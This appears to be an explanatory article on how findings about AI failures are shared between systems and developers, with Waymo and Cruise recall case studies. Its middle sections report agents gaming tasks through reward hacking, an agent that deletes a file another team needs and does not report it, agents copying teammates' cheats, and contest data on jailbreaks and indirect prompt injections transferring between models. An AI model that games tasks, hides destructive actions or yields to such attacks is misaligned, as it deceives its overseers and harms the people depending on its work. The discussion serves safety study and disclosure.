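# Sharing discovered failures between AI systems, developers and deployments

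## What it means to share a failure, and the argument for doing it

In AI safety, sharing discovered failures means passing on the lessons of one AI system's failure to people who build or run other systems that might fail the same way. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same truck. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the company's software had wrongly predicted how the towed truck would move.

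Those two cars belonged to one company and ran its software. The systems at risk often have different owners, who may compete and may not know they share a problem. Aviation, nuclear power and computer security have had channels for reporting failures for decades. The channels for AI are new, and their users do not yet agree on what to call the things they share.

### Words for things going wrong

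A failure mode is a repeatable way in which a system goes wrong. The two Phoenix collisions, for example, were separate events with the same failure mode. Reliability engineers also distinguish the mode from its cause (the defect behind it) and its effect (the damage or disruption that follows). This matters for sharing because two systems can have the same failure mode with different causes, and a repair usually addresses the cause.

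Flaw, the broadest term, means any condition or behaviour that lets a system break a stated or implied safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, uses the word in this sense. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit on purpose. The standard example in AI is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

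Longpre and colleagues define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They distinguish the terms only by who uses them, with safety engineers using "hazard" and security professionals using "vulnerability". But security work also involves an adversary. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes safety work as protecting outsiders from the AI system, and security work as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. A useful security report therefore needs more information about the attacker.

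An incident is a real event in which harm, loss or a policy violation occurred. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

One case can illustrate all six terms. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a hypothetical maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and takes the wrong action, although no single component seems to have failed. Presenting old instructions as current is the failure mode. It is also a flaw, since anyone who installs such an assistant expects valid instructions from it, whether or not a written policy requires them. The old document is a hazard as long as it stays in the store. The case becomes an incident if the technician wrecks a machine, or a near miss if a colleague notices the revision date first.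 If an outsider could plant a false document in the same store, the lack of checking is also a vulnerability.

How people label a failure depends partly on where they look. Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels: a technical component, the loop in which an agent acts and checks its own work, the agent's conduct within the limits of its authority, and the surrounding network and governance. A severe incident can span all four, so several accounts of what failed may be correct. A sender who reports only one may leave out the part that the recipient's system shares with the one that failed.

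The definitions also conflict, most of all over near misses. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), reserves "incident" for actual harm and classes near misses as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and defines a hazard as a condition of the system rather than an event. Laws differ too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened, whereas California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and so raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed.

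The definition matters because most of the lessons are probably in near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. A rule that counts only harm would therefore miss most of what hospitals learn from. We don't know whether AI has similar ratios, and it will be hard to find out for now, since Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses.

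Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. This is a serious problem for anyone compiling statistics, but it matters less for sharing, because the failure mode is what's worth sharing, and one well-described occurrence may be enough to convey it.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Three activities tend to run together in discussions of AI failures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May of that year, separates them. The Forum is an industry body of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Its comparison runs along four dimensions:

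| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set window | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
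| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Suppose the maintenance assistant does wreck a machine. Its maker responds by switching off the document search and helping the customer recover. It reports the failure by notifying the authority that the law names. It shares the failure by telling other makers of such assistants to check their own document stores, and ideally those makers have already shared useful findings with it. Only sharing is aimed directly at the systems that could fail next. Response deals with the system that has already failed, and a report helps other systems only if the authority acts on it.

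The Frontier Model Forum gives practical reasons for keeping the three apart. Companies will share less in an exchange if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. A duty to report does not create the staff and procedures needed to respond. Deadlines set as if companies already know the root cause will produce hasty, unreliable reports. The Forum would also leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad reporting duties make important signals harder to find.

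That last recommendation should carry slightly less weight because the Forum's members are companies that would bear such duties. But the underlying distinction has independent support. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People do not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Unlike the Forum, Wei and Heim allow that near-miss reporting could be mandatory, provided that nobody is penalized for reporting their own near misses.

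Two ways of passing on a failure fit the Forum's scheme poorly. In fleet learning, a company changes every copy of its system based on what one copy encountered, so the information never has to leave the company. In coordinated disclosure, the finder, often an outside researcher, tells the affected makers privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. This is neither a continuing exchange nor a notice to an authority. Sharing a failure, in the broad sense, includes both of these, the Forum's "information sharing", and any report that an authority passes along.

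### What can be passed on

"We told them about it" can describe very different deliveries. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016), in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, written for the US standards agency NIST, list what security teams send each other, from short alerts and accounts of attackers' methods to ready-made settings for detection tools. Findings about AI failures allow a similar ladder, here from least to most usable:

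1. A warning that a certain kind of failure exists. The recipient learns that there is something to look for, and little else.
2. A description of what the system did and under what conditions. Detail decides its worth. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need the model, its version, the way the user reached it and the user's location, yet most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.
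3. Examples, meaning the actual inputs and outputs that show the failure. The recipient can try them on its own system the same day.
4. A test, which adds to the examples a rule for scoring the results. The recipient can then measure how often its system fails, and measure again after each change.
5. A detection rule, or a safeguard classifier: a separate model that screens a main model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. The recipient can run it alongside its own system without retraining anything.
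6. A finished fix, such as a software update, which the recipient only has to install.

The higher rungs save the recipient work, but they tend to fit fewer recipients. Anyone can read a warning, but a software update for one company's cars is useless in another's. A rule that checks the revision date of every procedure targets the failure mode, so it would catch the maintenance assistant's failure whatever the cause. Cleaning up a document store targets the cause, and helps only the company that owns the store. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability holds only for the exact configuration tested, and that a change of prompt, model, tool or workflow calls for retesting whatever it affects. A fix that worked elsewhere is a good candidate, but the recipient still needs to test it in its own system.

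A person has to read a free-text report to work out whom it concerns. *FLARE-AI* produces machine-readable reports, so that software can send a report on a named model to the relevant developers, coordinators and databases.

### The argument in five premises

The case for sharing is that it allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase that Johnson and colleagues credit to the security specialist Tony Sager. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) make the same case for AI in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, arguing that policymakers and organisations can learn from harms elsewhere in the world and so prevent repeats. The idea is attractive, but it is more a hope than an argument. Concluding from it that people who find failures should pass them on requires at least five premises.

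*Failures recur across systems.* A failure is said to transfer when it is found in one system and also occurs in another. The premise requires only that enough failures transfer, and predictably enough for the sender to guess who else is at risk. This is almost trivially true of two cars with the same software, but for two models that rival companies trained separately, it is a substantive claim about how such models resemble each other. Longpre and colleagues use the term "universal flaws" for cases where a single flaw can affect many general-purpose systems at once.

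*A finding can take a form that others can use.* There must be some description, more detailed than "we had a problem" but short of the system's complete internals, that an outsider can understand. The sender must also be able to produce it without excessive effort or expense, and without handing over its model or its users' private data.

*Recipients act on it in time.* According to Johnson and colleagues, information from outside has value only to the extent that the recipient is equipped to act on it. Acting also takes judgement, because someone has to decide that the finding is correct and relevant before changing a working system. Sharing prevents nothing unless the finding arrives before the recipient would have made the same discovery unaided, and the recipient acts on it before its own system fails.

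*Those who hold findings have reason to pass them on.* This is a claim about motives. The holder may be a company, an outside researcher or an ordinary user, and the reason may be self-interest, professional norms or a legal duty. That reason has to outweigh the legal risk and the possible damage to the holder's reputation or competitive position. The fact that everyone would be better off if everyone shared is not enough, because each company might still prefer to receive findings and send none.

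Sharing a finding prevents a failure only if all four conditions hold (recurrence, usable form, timely action and motive), which can be unlikely even when each is fairly likely. As an invented example, if each condition held for seven in ten findings, independently of the others, sharing would prevent a failure for only about a quarter of findings. Sharing could still be well worthwhile, since the benefit of preventing one failure may outweigh the effort wasted on many messages.

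*Passing findings on does not help attackers more than defenders.* If this premise fails, sharing leaves people less safe than silence would have, whereas a failure of one of the other four usually just wastes effort. A developer can use a working jailbreak as a test case, but someone else can use it to misuse the developer's model. Risks that arise from spreading true information are called information hazards. The premise allows that sharing may help attackers, as long as it helps defenders at least as much. Whether it does can depend on the audience, the timing and the rung of the ladder. Warning three security teams, for example, is very different from posting the working input in public. The premise is easy to meet when there is no adversary, as with the oddly towed pickup truck, but for a jailbreak it may be the hardest of the five to meet.

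## When one system's failure predicts another's

AI models from rival companies have a good deal in common, including many of their mistakes. The similarity is less obvious than between two cars with the same software, because different teams train the models and keep much of their method secret.

### Why separate systems fail alike

The simplest cause is a common base model. Many companies adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch, and a flaw in the original may well remain in every adapted version. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues studied the broader "component-sharing hypothesis" that models with shared components are more likely to have correlated outputs. The extreme case is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan argued in 2021 that firms can be worse off if they all screen job applicants with the same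 algorithm.

Models without a common base can still share training data, because developers draw on much the same public text. Many models will learn a mistake that is widespread in that text. Developers also use similar training methods. Reinforcement learning, for instance, rewards a model for reaching a desired result, which can teach it to exploit gaps in the scoring instead of doing the task. Some developers train a model on another model's outputs, which can pass on the other model's errors along with its knowledge. Companies also buy from the same suppliers, and in 2026 one faulty test environment affected four AI companies.

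Attackers can also cause the same failure in several systems, though they don't make the models more alike. Someone who finds a technique that works on one chatbot can try it on all the others the same day. CERT/CC, a long-standing American clearing house for reports of software flaws, has issued a notice about jailbreaks that affect many vendors.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. The researchers compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. Two good models agree most of the time because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong. On HELM, the two models gave the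 same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%.

Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who miss a question presumably tend to choose the tempting ones too. Part of the agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from similarities between the models.

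Models give the same wrong answers even more often when they are related. On Hugging Face, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. When two related Meta models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. This makes it harder to decide whom to warn, since the system most likely to share a flaw may belong to a company with no visible link to the first system's developer.

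The same researchers simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit, so not every shared rejection was an error. But the firms' judgements were clearly not independent, even though they used different models.

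Better models might be expected to have fewer blind spots in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the opposite. Their measure of similarity is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. A value of 0 means that the models are no more alike than that, and higher values mean that their mistakes overlap more. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which points to training methods as one of the causes.

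Comparing only models from different developers removes the effect of a company building one of its models from another, but not the effect of a company training on a rival's outputs, so some of the convergence may be copying. Both studies also rely mostly on multiple-choice questions, and the models they tested are now old.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

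These figures still don't give a sender quite what it needs. They describe how alike two errors are once both models have failed, whereas the sender wants to know how likely the second model is to fail at all, given that the first one has. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, supply the missing piece. They had 15 openly downloadable models judge whether claims were true, and split the rate at which two models accept the same false claim into two parts:

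P(both err) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

Here e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. If both error rates equal e, the probability that the second model errs on a claim the first got wrong is e + ρ(1 − e).

The correlation ρ averaged 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 across families when one method was used to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, then once one model has accepted a particular false claim, the chance that the other accepts it too rises from 10% to 42% within a family and to 33% across families. A failure in a rival's system is therefore evidence about one's own, though in this example one's own system would still avoid the error about two times in three. Gorbett and colleagues also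 found that pairing models from different families hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim (8.9% of false claims, against 9.8% within families), because the models' separate error rates matter as much as the correlation.

### Attacks that carry over

A wrong answer in a quiz is seldom dangerous, so evidence on deliberate attacks is closer to the failures that people want to share. In 2023 Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson reported attacks on language models that they described in their title as "universal and transferable".

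Large public contests have since provided data on how often attacks that work on one model also work on others. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran one with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents, built on 22 models, to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. Most models gave in to nearly all the forbidden behaviours within ten tries at each, and the attacks also worked on the two new models. One attack, with minimal changes, worked for 45% to 58% of the behaviours on three Google models, and for 33% on models from two other companies.

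A later contest, which tested indirect prompt injection, gives a clearer picture of who should warn whom. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

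The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, and transfer was lopsided. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit something fundamental to overcome strong safety training, while simpler tricks work on weak models.

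Forty-four attacks is a small sample. Contestants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may inflate the transfer rates. The rates could also be too low, because many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had first worked against. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

If the pattern holds, anyone who breaks the most robust model should tell everybody, and the maker of that model can ignore most attacks on weak ones. That developer would therefore gain the least from an exchange, even though attacks on its model would be the most useful to others. The contest's organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set only to the British and American government institutes. A company did not automatically receive the attacks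 that had broken a stronger rival's model, although those were the most likely to work on its own.

### Rare does not mean absent

The best counter-evidence is that models differ widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. The benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent told to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

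OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Models from a single developer can also differ widely. Gray Swan gives 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

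Vulnerability to jailbreaks varies similarly between models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. So shared causes do not make every model fail in the same way at the same rate, and some developers have evidently found ways to suppress such failures.

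A suppressed failure can still occur. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one cheat in n runs is 1 − 0.992ⁿ. That is 55% after a hundred runs and practically certain after a thousand, which is not many for a widely used agent. A developer who tests the model a hundred times therefore has a 45% chance of seeing no cheating. Makers of well-behaved models may need a warning more than others do, because they are less likely to find the problem on their own.

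The rate also depends on what agents see their teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and the rate reached 94% when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave in a team.

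Other tests also suggest that cheating is nearly universal among models. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute calls its cheating rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, in which all but one model cheated under ordinary conditions. Cheating was more consistent across these models than the effect of telling them not to cheat. The strictest instruction reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated, and four cheated more after being told not to.

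"Cheating" is a very broad description. A description of a specific trick for fooling a specific scoring program will apply to far fewer systems, but it will give their developers something to fix.

### What one warning is worth

A simple formula shows when a finding is worth sending to a given recipient:

V = p(1 − k)fL − c.

V is the value of the warning, and p is the chance that the recipient's system has the flaw. k is the chance that a recipient whose system has the flaw already knows about it, and f is the chance that a newly warned recipient fixes the flaw before it does harm. L is the loss the fix would prevent, and c is the cost of handling the message. The formula leaves out any help the message gives attackers.

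In an invented example, a flaw could cost the recipient $10 million. Let p be 0.6, roughly the middle of the range for attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, with k at 0.3 and f at 0.5. The chance that the recipient has the flaw and doesn't know it is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Half of such recipients fix it in time, so the warning has a 0.21 chance of preventing the loss. It is therefore worth 0.21 × $10 million, or $2.1 million, before handling costs, which are rarely close to that much.

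How often a failure occurs should be counted mainly in L, not in p. Even when two models certainly have the same flaw, the one that shows it in 0.8% of runs will usually do less damage than the one that shows it in 62.8%. Secrecy affects k. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some jailbreak bounty programs have confidentiality terms that do not clearly allow researchers to tell other affected developers. Those developers are then less likely to know about the jailbreak already, so a warning that does reach them is worth more.

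If p falls to 0.001, as it might for a fault in one company's own document store, and everything else stays the same, the warning is worth $3,500 before costs. If checking it takes $5,000 worth of an engineer's time, sending it costs more than it saves on average. A thousand such warnings would cost $5 million to check and prevent an expected $3.5 million of losses, because on average only one recipient would have the flaw.

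The break-even point is p = c / ((1 − k)fL). With a $10 million loss and a $5,000 check, that is about 0.14%, so a serious flaw justifies a warning even when the probability is low. With a $100,000 loss it is 14%, and most speculative warnings about minor flaws would fall below that threshold.

The formula also leaves out the effect of earlier messages. People who have read hundreds of irrelevant warnings will be slower to act on the next one, which lowers f even for good messages. If f drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the $2.1 million warning is worth $420,000. A sender can limit the damage by attaching a test that the recipient can run automatically, so that checking a doubtful warning takes minutes instead of days.

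## How a self-driving fleet learns, and where the learning stops

Fleet learning, in which a company changes every copy of a system based on what one copy encountered, should be the easiest kind of sharing. The cars in a robotaxi fleet share most of their software and therefore most of their faults. One company holds the evidence, controls every car, has an obvious motive to fix them, and doesn't have to tell outsiders anything that might help an attacker. Of the five premises behind the case for sharing, the only one still in serious doubt is that the company will act in time.

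Self-driving cars learn from each other's mistakes through the company's engineers, not directly from one another as people often imagine. Waymo has encouraged that misconception by writing of its updates "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". When a car mishandles a flooded road, it records what happened and sends data to the company, whose engineers decide whether the event matters, change the software, test the change and install it on every car. Until then, the car that made the mistake is as likely as any other to make it again. Some simple facts reach the cars faster, because the company can mark a closed road on the map that all its cars use.

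### From one car to all of them

Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 is a good example of the process because the company had to give a dated account of it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, since children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on while the arm was still out.

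The first step is detection. Waymo detected the September event through its monitoring; nobody had issued a ticket for it. Outsiders detect failures too. NHTSA began its investigation in October after a media report about a Waymo car that drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

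Next, in triage, staff decide which events engineers should examine. A single odd manoeuvre in two million miles is easy to dismiss. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus problem in October while investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release.

Engineers reconstruct the event in simulation to find its cause and test a fix. They replay the recorded scene with a new version of the software in control, and can vary the speeds and positions so that the fix isn't specific to one recording. Waymo did something similar after very heavy fog caused problems for its service in a San Francisco neighbourhood. The team ran the scene on a newer release and found that the software would have handled the fog.

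The school-bus failure came from an earlier update, which shows that fleet learning can spread a new fault as efficiently as a repair. Waymo's cars had long been programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

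Once engineers have diagnosed a failure, they can retrain a model, change a rule, edit the map or restrict where and when the cars drive. For school buses, Waymo made staying stopped for flashing lights a higher priority than getting out of the way.

The engineers then run regression tests, which check the new version against situations that the old one handled well. These tests can only catch failures in the situations they include. The trouble came from combining the feature for making way with the new prediction method, so each may have worked well alone.

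A company usually releases the new version in stages, so that any new fault reaches only some cars at first. Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November.

Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to issue the recall, and the company filed it on 10 December, 23 days after the last of the 3,067 cars had received the new software. An American vehicle recall is a formal declaration that a product has a safety defect, and it doesn't require anyone to take a car to a garage. Waymo owns all its cars, so it had no customers to notify.

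### How many repeats before the fix

The best measure of how well a fleet learns is how often a failure recurs between its first appearance and an effective repair. The first four rows below come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA, and the last comes from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Failure | First known event | Known repeats before the fix was complete | Remedy | Vehicles |
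|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting an oddly towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | 1 | Software, 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 | 444 |
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | At least 12 | Software, 5 to 17 November 2025 | 3,067 |
| Entering a flooded road | 20 April 2026 | None listed | Driving restrictions the same day; software still in development in May | 3,791 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | At least 12 | Software, 16 to 29 June 2026 | 3,871 |
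| Entering closed freeway lanes | October or early November 2026 | At least 10 | No freeway driving; software still in development at the end of November | 4,488 |

The tow-truck case went about as well as a software repair can. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck did not stop after the first collision, and the second happened several minutes later, too soon for any engineering team to have written and tested new software. The first cars received the update after nine days and the last after 32, and Waymo listed no further collisions. But this is weak evidence that the update worked, because Waymo also described such towing arrangements as exceptionally rare, and the fleet might have gone a long time without meeting another one.

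School buses are a better test, because the cars meet them every school day. Police or school authorities issued 12 tickets for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. The problem continued after the update. In mid-December the Austin school district gathered buses and stop-arm equipment in a parking lot for half a day so that Waymo could collect data. The district had documented 19 violations by late November. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. By mid-January the district had reported at least four more violations, according to Developments Today's *Austin's school-bus incidents have become a test of autonomous learning claims*, a summary of reporting by *Wired*.

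In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. It covers 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo finished updating the fleet.

Although most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, the update may have reduced their rate. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, and the period afterwards was much longer. If NHTSA had counted 40 incidents in those two months and 60 over the next nine months of school, for example, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because the agency's summary marks the totals as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says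 Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

The later violations have at least two possible explanations. The update may not have fully repaired the fault that Waymo had found, or the cars may also have been passing buses for another reason, such as failing to recognise a stop arm. The data collection in the parking lot suggests that Waymo suspected another cause, although NHTSA has not yet determined which explanation is right. Waymo told reporters that it had received no tickets since March 2026. If the violations stopped then, the effective repair took about six months from the first known event. But the lack of tickets doesn't prove that the violations stopped, since the first known event didn't lead to a ticket either.

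A company can stop a failure from recurring without understanding it. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were arriving and leaving, and in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would. Keeping the cars off the road at those times would have prevented most repeats in Austin, whatever the cause.

Waymo took this approach to floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026). The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). This made the cars less likely to meet floodwater but did not improve their ability to judge it. Waymo had no software repair when it filed the recall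 on 6 May, and NHTSA replied that it would need an amended report describing one.

Restrictions work only if they cover every way into the danger, as the construction-zone recall shows. On 11 April 2026, one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones from an open lane into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives no total. These events add up to 13, but the true number is probably higher because Waymo also mentioned unspecified "other events".

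Ten of those 13 events happened on the same day as an earlier one. Identical cars that encounter the same badly understood closure will tend to make the same mistake, and on a busy road they may reach it within minutes of each other. Human drivers vary, so some would notice the cones. A software release that takes weeks can't prevent same-day repeats. Waymo would have needed something like a circuit breaker, which keeps the other cars away from a place as soon as one has gone wrong there, before anyone knows why.

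The June update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, prioritise them over other freeway hazards and slow down when in doubt. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. But there were eight more cases of cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo sent out another update on 6 November, and that three cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. Including the 13 events in the spring, there were at least 24 in seven months.

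The date of the last three determines whether they count against the November update. Rivers, citing the recall documents, gives 9 November. A California official quoted in the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, which would be before the update. The two accounts may describe different events, but if they describe the same one, the recall documents are probably more reliable, since Waymo had no reason to choose a date that made its update look worse.

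California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then took its cars off freeways in every market, though the order applied only to California. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It had already fixed the second problem with software.

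None of the school-bus events covered by the 2025 recall or the closed-lane events that autumn involved a collision, and Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But a fleet can be safe on average and still be slow to unlearn a particular mistake that endangers road workers.

### Cruise learned from one crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a worse accident, but it is not known to have happened again. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon halted its driverless service everywhere. In November it recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that its cars would stay where they were after a similar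 collision.

Taking every car off the road is the surest and most expensive way to prevent a second failure, and Cruise had not done it freely. Regulators mainly complained that Cruise had not been candid, since its early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and later admitted in a criminal settlement that it had filed a false report. A rival that relied on those first reports would have learned that a car had hit a pedestrian, but not that it had moved again with her underneath, which was the failure worth checking for in its own cars.

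General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. It kept whatever recordings and tests Cruise had built up, and other operators had only what had become public. Some of those recordings and tests might have been useful to them. In August 2023, for example, nearly three years before Waymo's construction-zone recall, a Cruise car drove into a San Francisco construction site and got stuck in wet concrete.

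### What reaches other companies

Recall filings are the most detailed accounts of failures that rivals can count on seeing, but their quality varies a good deal. Waymo's school-bus filing explains that the software treated the car as being in the way, which is enough detail for a competent engineer at another company to write a test. The construction-zone filing attributes the failure to putting other freeway hazards first "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", so readers can't tell how often each happened. In all the Waymo filings from 2024 to mid-2026 described here, the field for the cause of the defect is blank, although the school-bus filing covers the cause elsewhere. None of them includes sensor recordings or a simulation file.

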